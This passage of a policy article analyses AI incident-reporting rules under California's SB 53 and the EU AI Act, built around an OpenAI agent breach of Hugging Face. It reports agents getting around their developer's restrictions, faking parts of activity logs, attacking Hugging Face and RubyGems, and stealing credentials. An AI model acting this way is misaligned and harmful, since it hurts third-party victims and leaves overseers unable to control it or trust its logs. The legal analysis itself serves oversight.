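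Because the AI Office put its questions in formal requests, an incomplete answer can lead to a fine by itself, whereas an incomplete voluntary disclosure probably can't. The Commission might therefore win a case about misleading answers even if it couldn't show that the attacks involved a breach of the Act. It would still have to overcome the objection that the Act doesn't cover models in testing.

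The United States has no general AI law, but it has so far restricted frontier models more forcefully than the EU has, by placing temporary export controls on two Anthropic models.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

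#### California's four categories

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises, which means that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage exceeds $1 billion.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
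4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody died or was injured in the breach, which rules out the first three. In July, Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions of the fourth. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions, though little was then known about whether they had tried to hide it. The later investigation strengthened the case for deception by finding that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

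The law's exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED reports that it does. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. An attack that caused limited financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than the deaths of 50 people, so a developer could reasonably say that it didn't show such an increase.

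Under SB 53, a developer has to determine whether an incident shows increased risk before it owes a report, but a state often needs the report to find that out. Legislators widened this gap by limiting some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January 2027.

A high reporting threshold could keep serious incidents from getting lost among minor ones, and a spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But a lower threshold would add little work for companies, because a report under SB 53 needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*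 reports that OpenAI itself has asked the state to strengthen the law.

#### The EU's definition of a serious incident

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that it is disputed whether OpenAI had to. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

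Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach, and lawyers appear to read "property" in this definition as physical objects, which the attack didn't damage. Legislators also wrote the definition for AI *systems*, which are products built for particular uses, and didn't adapt it when they later added the rules on general-purpose *models*. On this narrow reading, OpenAI had no duty to report.

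The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Under its guidelines, the duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. LawAI favours this reading because reporting is meant to tell regulators about systemic risks they can't otherwise see. But neither document binds the courts, and a company facing a fine of 3 per cent of turnover could fairly argue that it had relied on the text of the law.

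The developer also has to decide whether the Act covers the model. The breach involved both the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

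The definition matters in cases like the RubyGems incident in May, when OpenAI's agents flooded the service with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it told the Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

LawAI's proposals for California would replace most of these judgements with events a company can observe. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its controls, or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone was hurt. The state could compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have to be reported under these rules, without anyone first deciding how close it came to a catastrophe.

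### Would companies test less?

Penalties could make companies less willing to look for problems. If a company's test shows novices completing 25 steps, a regulator can demand the written results and a claimant's lawyer may obtain them, whereas a company that never runs the test has nothing to hand over. Lawyers for companies that do test might also advise engineers to discuss worrying results by phone rather than in writing. If many companies responded in these ways, tougher penalties would leave regulators and the companies themselves knowing less about dangerous models.

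Arnold and Llerena explain that if a law makes a company report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, the company benefits from doing fewer or weaker ones. California's law already has this flaw. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

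There is little evidence on how AI developers respond to penalties. Employers in New York City had reason to withhold bad audits, and some did. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to a regulator that can impose large fines. This counts against the objection that penalties discourage disclosure, but the victim had already made the attack public. OpenAI's silence about RubyGems fits the objection better, though uncertainty about the law could also explain that silence.

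#### Requiring the tests

The most direct way to stop companies from avoiding knowledge of problems is to require testing by law, as Article 55 of the EU AI Act does. The Commission can fine companies for negligent as well as intentional violations, so ignorance is a poor defence. LawAI proposes also requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

A duty to test doesn't guarantee a good test. A company could give five novices an hour each with a cautious version of the model and report that it found nothing. Standard testing procedures would make this harder, and an outside evaluator who could repeat the test might expose it.

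#### Treating honest reports more gently

A company that has found a problem and thinks only about money will report it when the fine for a reported problem is smaller than the expected fine for a hidden one. If the fine for concealment is $1.5 billion and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, hiding the problem costs $75 million on average, so the regulator could impose a substantial fine on a reported problem and reporting would still cost less. If the maximum fine is $3 million, hiding the problem costs $150,000 on average at the same chance of discovery, and almost any fine for a reported problem would make hiding it cheaper.

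The Commission's template for incident reports states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. LawAI suggests going further and giving those who report incidents protection from sanctions, as in aviation. But a careless developer could then escape punishment for any accident by reporting it promptly. To prevent this, the protection could cover only fines for the reported incident, and lapse if the developer left out something important or let the same failure happen again.

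A promise of leniency from the state also shouldn't prevent victims, including companies like Hugging Face, from seeking compensation. LawAI thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act arguably applies to developers whose agents break into other people's systems, though courts would have to decide what a company intended when its agents acted without instructions.

#### Keeping reports confidential

Companies may report more if competitors and journalists can't read the reports. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, although the governor and members of the legislature can receive versions with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary.

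If reports are kept secret, other companies with the same flaw may not learn of it. Under SB 53, the state can share reports with the federal government but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI recommends alerting those developers confidentially and publishing anonymised findings. If agents had escaped through a flaw in widely used software, an alert would let other companies fix it without learning which developer had reported it.

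#### Limiting what courts can use

Keeping whole audit reports out of court would make candid audits less risky, but it would deprive injured people of evidence they need. A narrower rule would protect only the auditor's opinions and recommendations. If the auditor wrote that the company's pathogen tests were "seriously inadequate", a claimant couldn't quote the phrase in court but could still obtain the test transcripts and ask another expert to judge them. The company would then gain nothing by avoiding the audit, as long as it had to run the tests and keep the transcripts anyway. LawAI's proposals for California include a duty to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.
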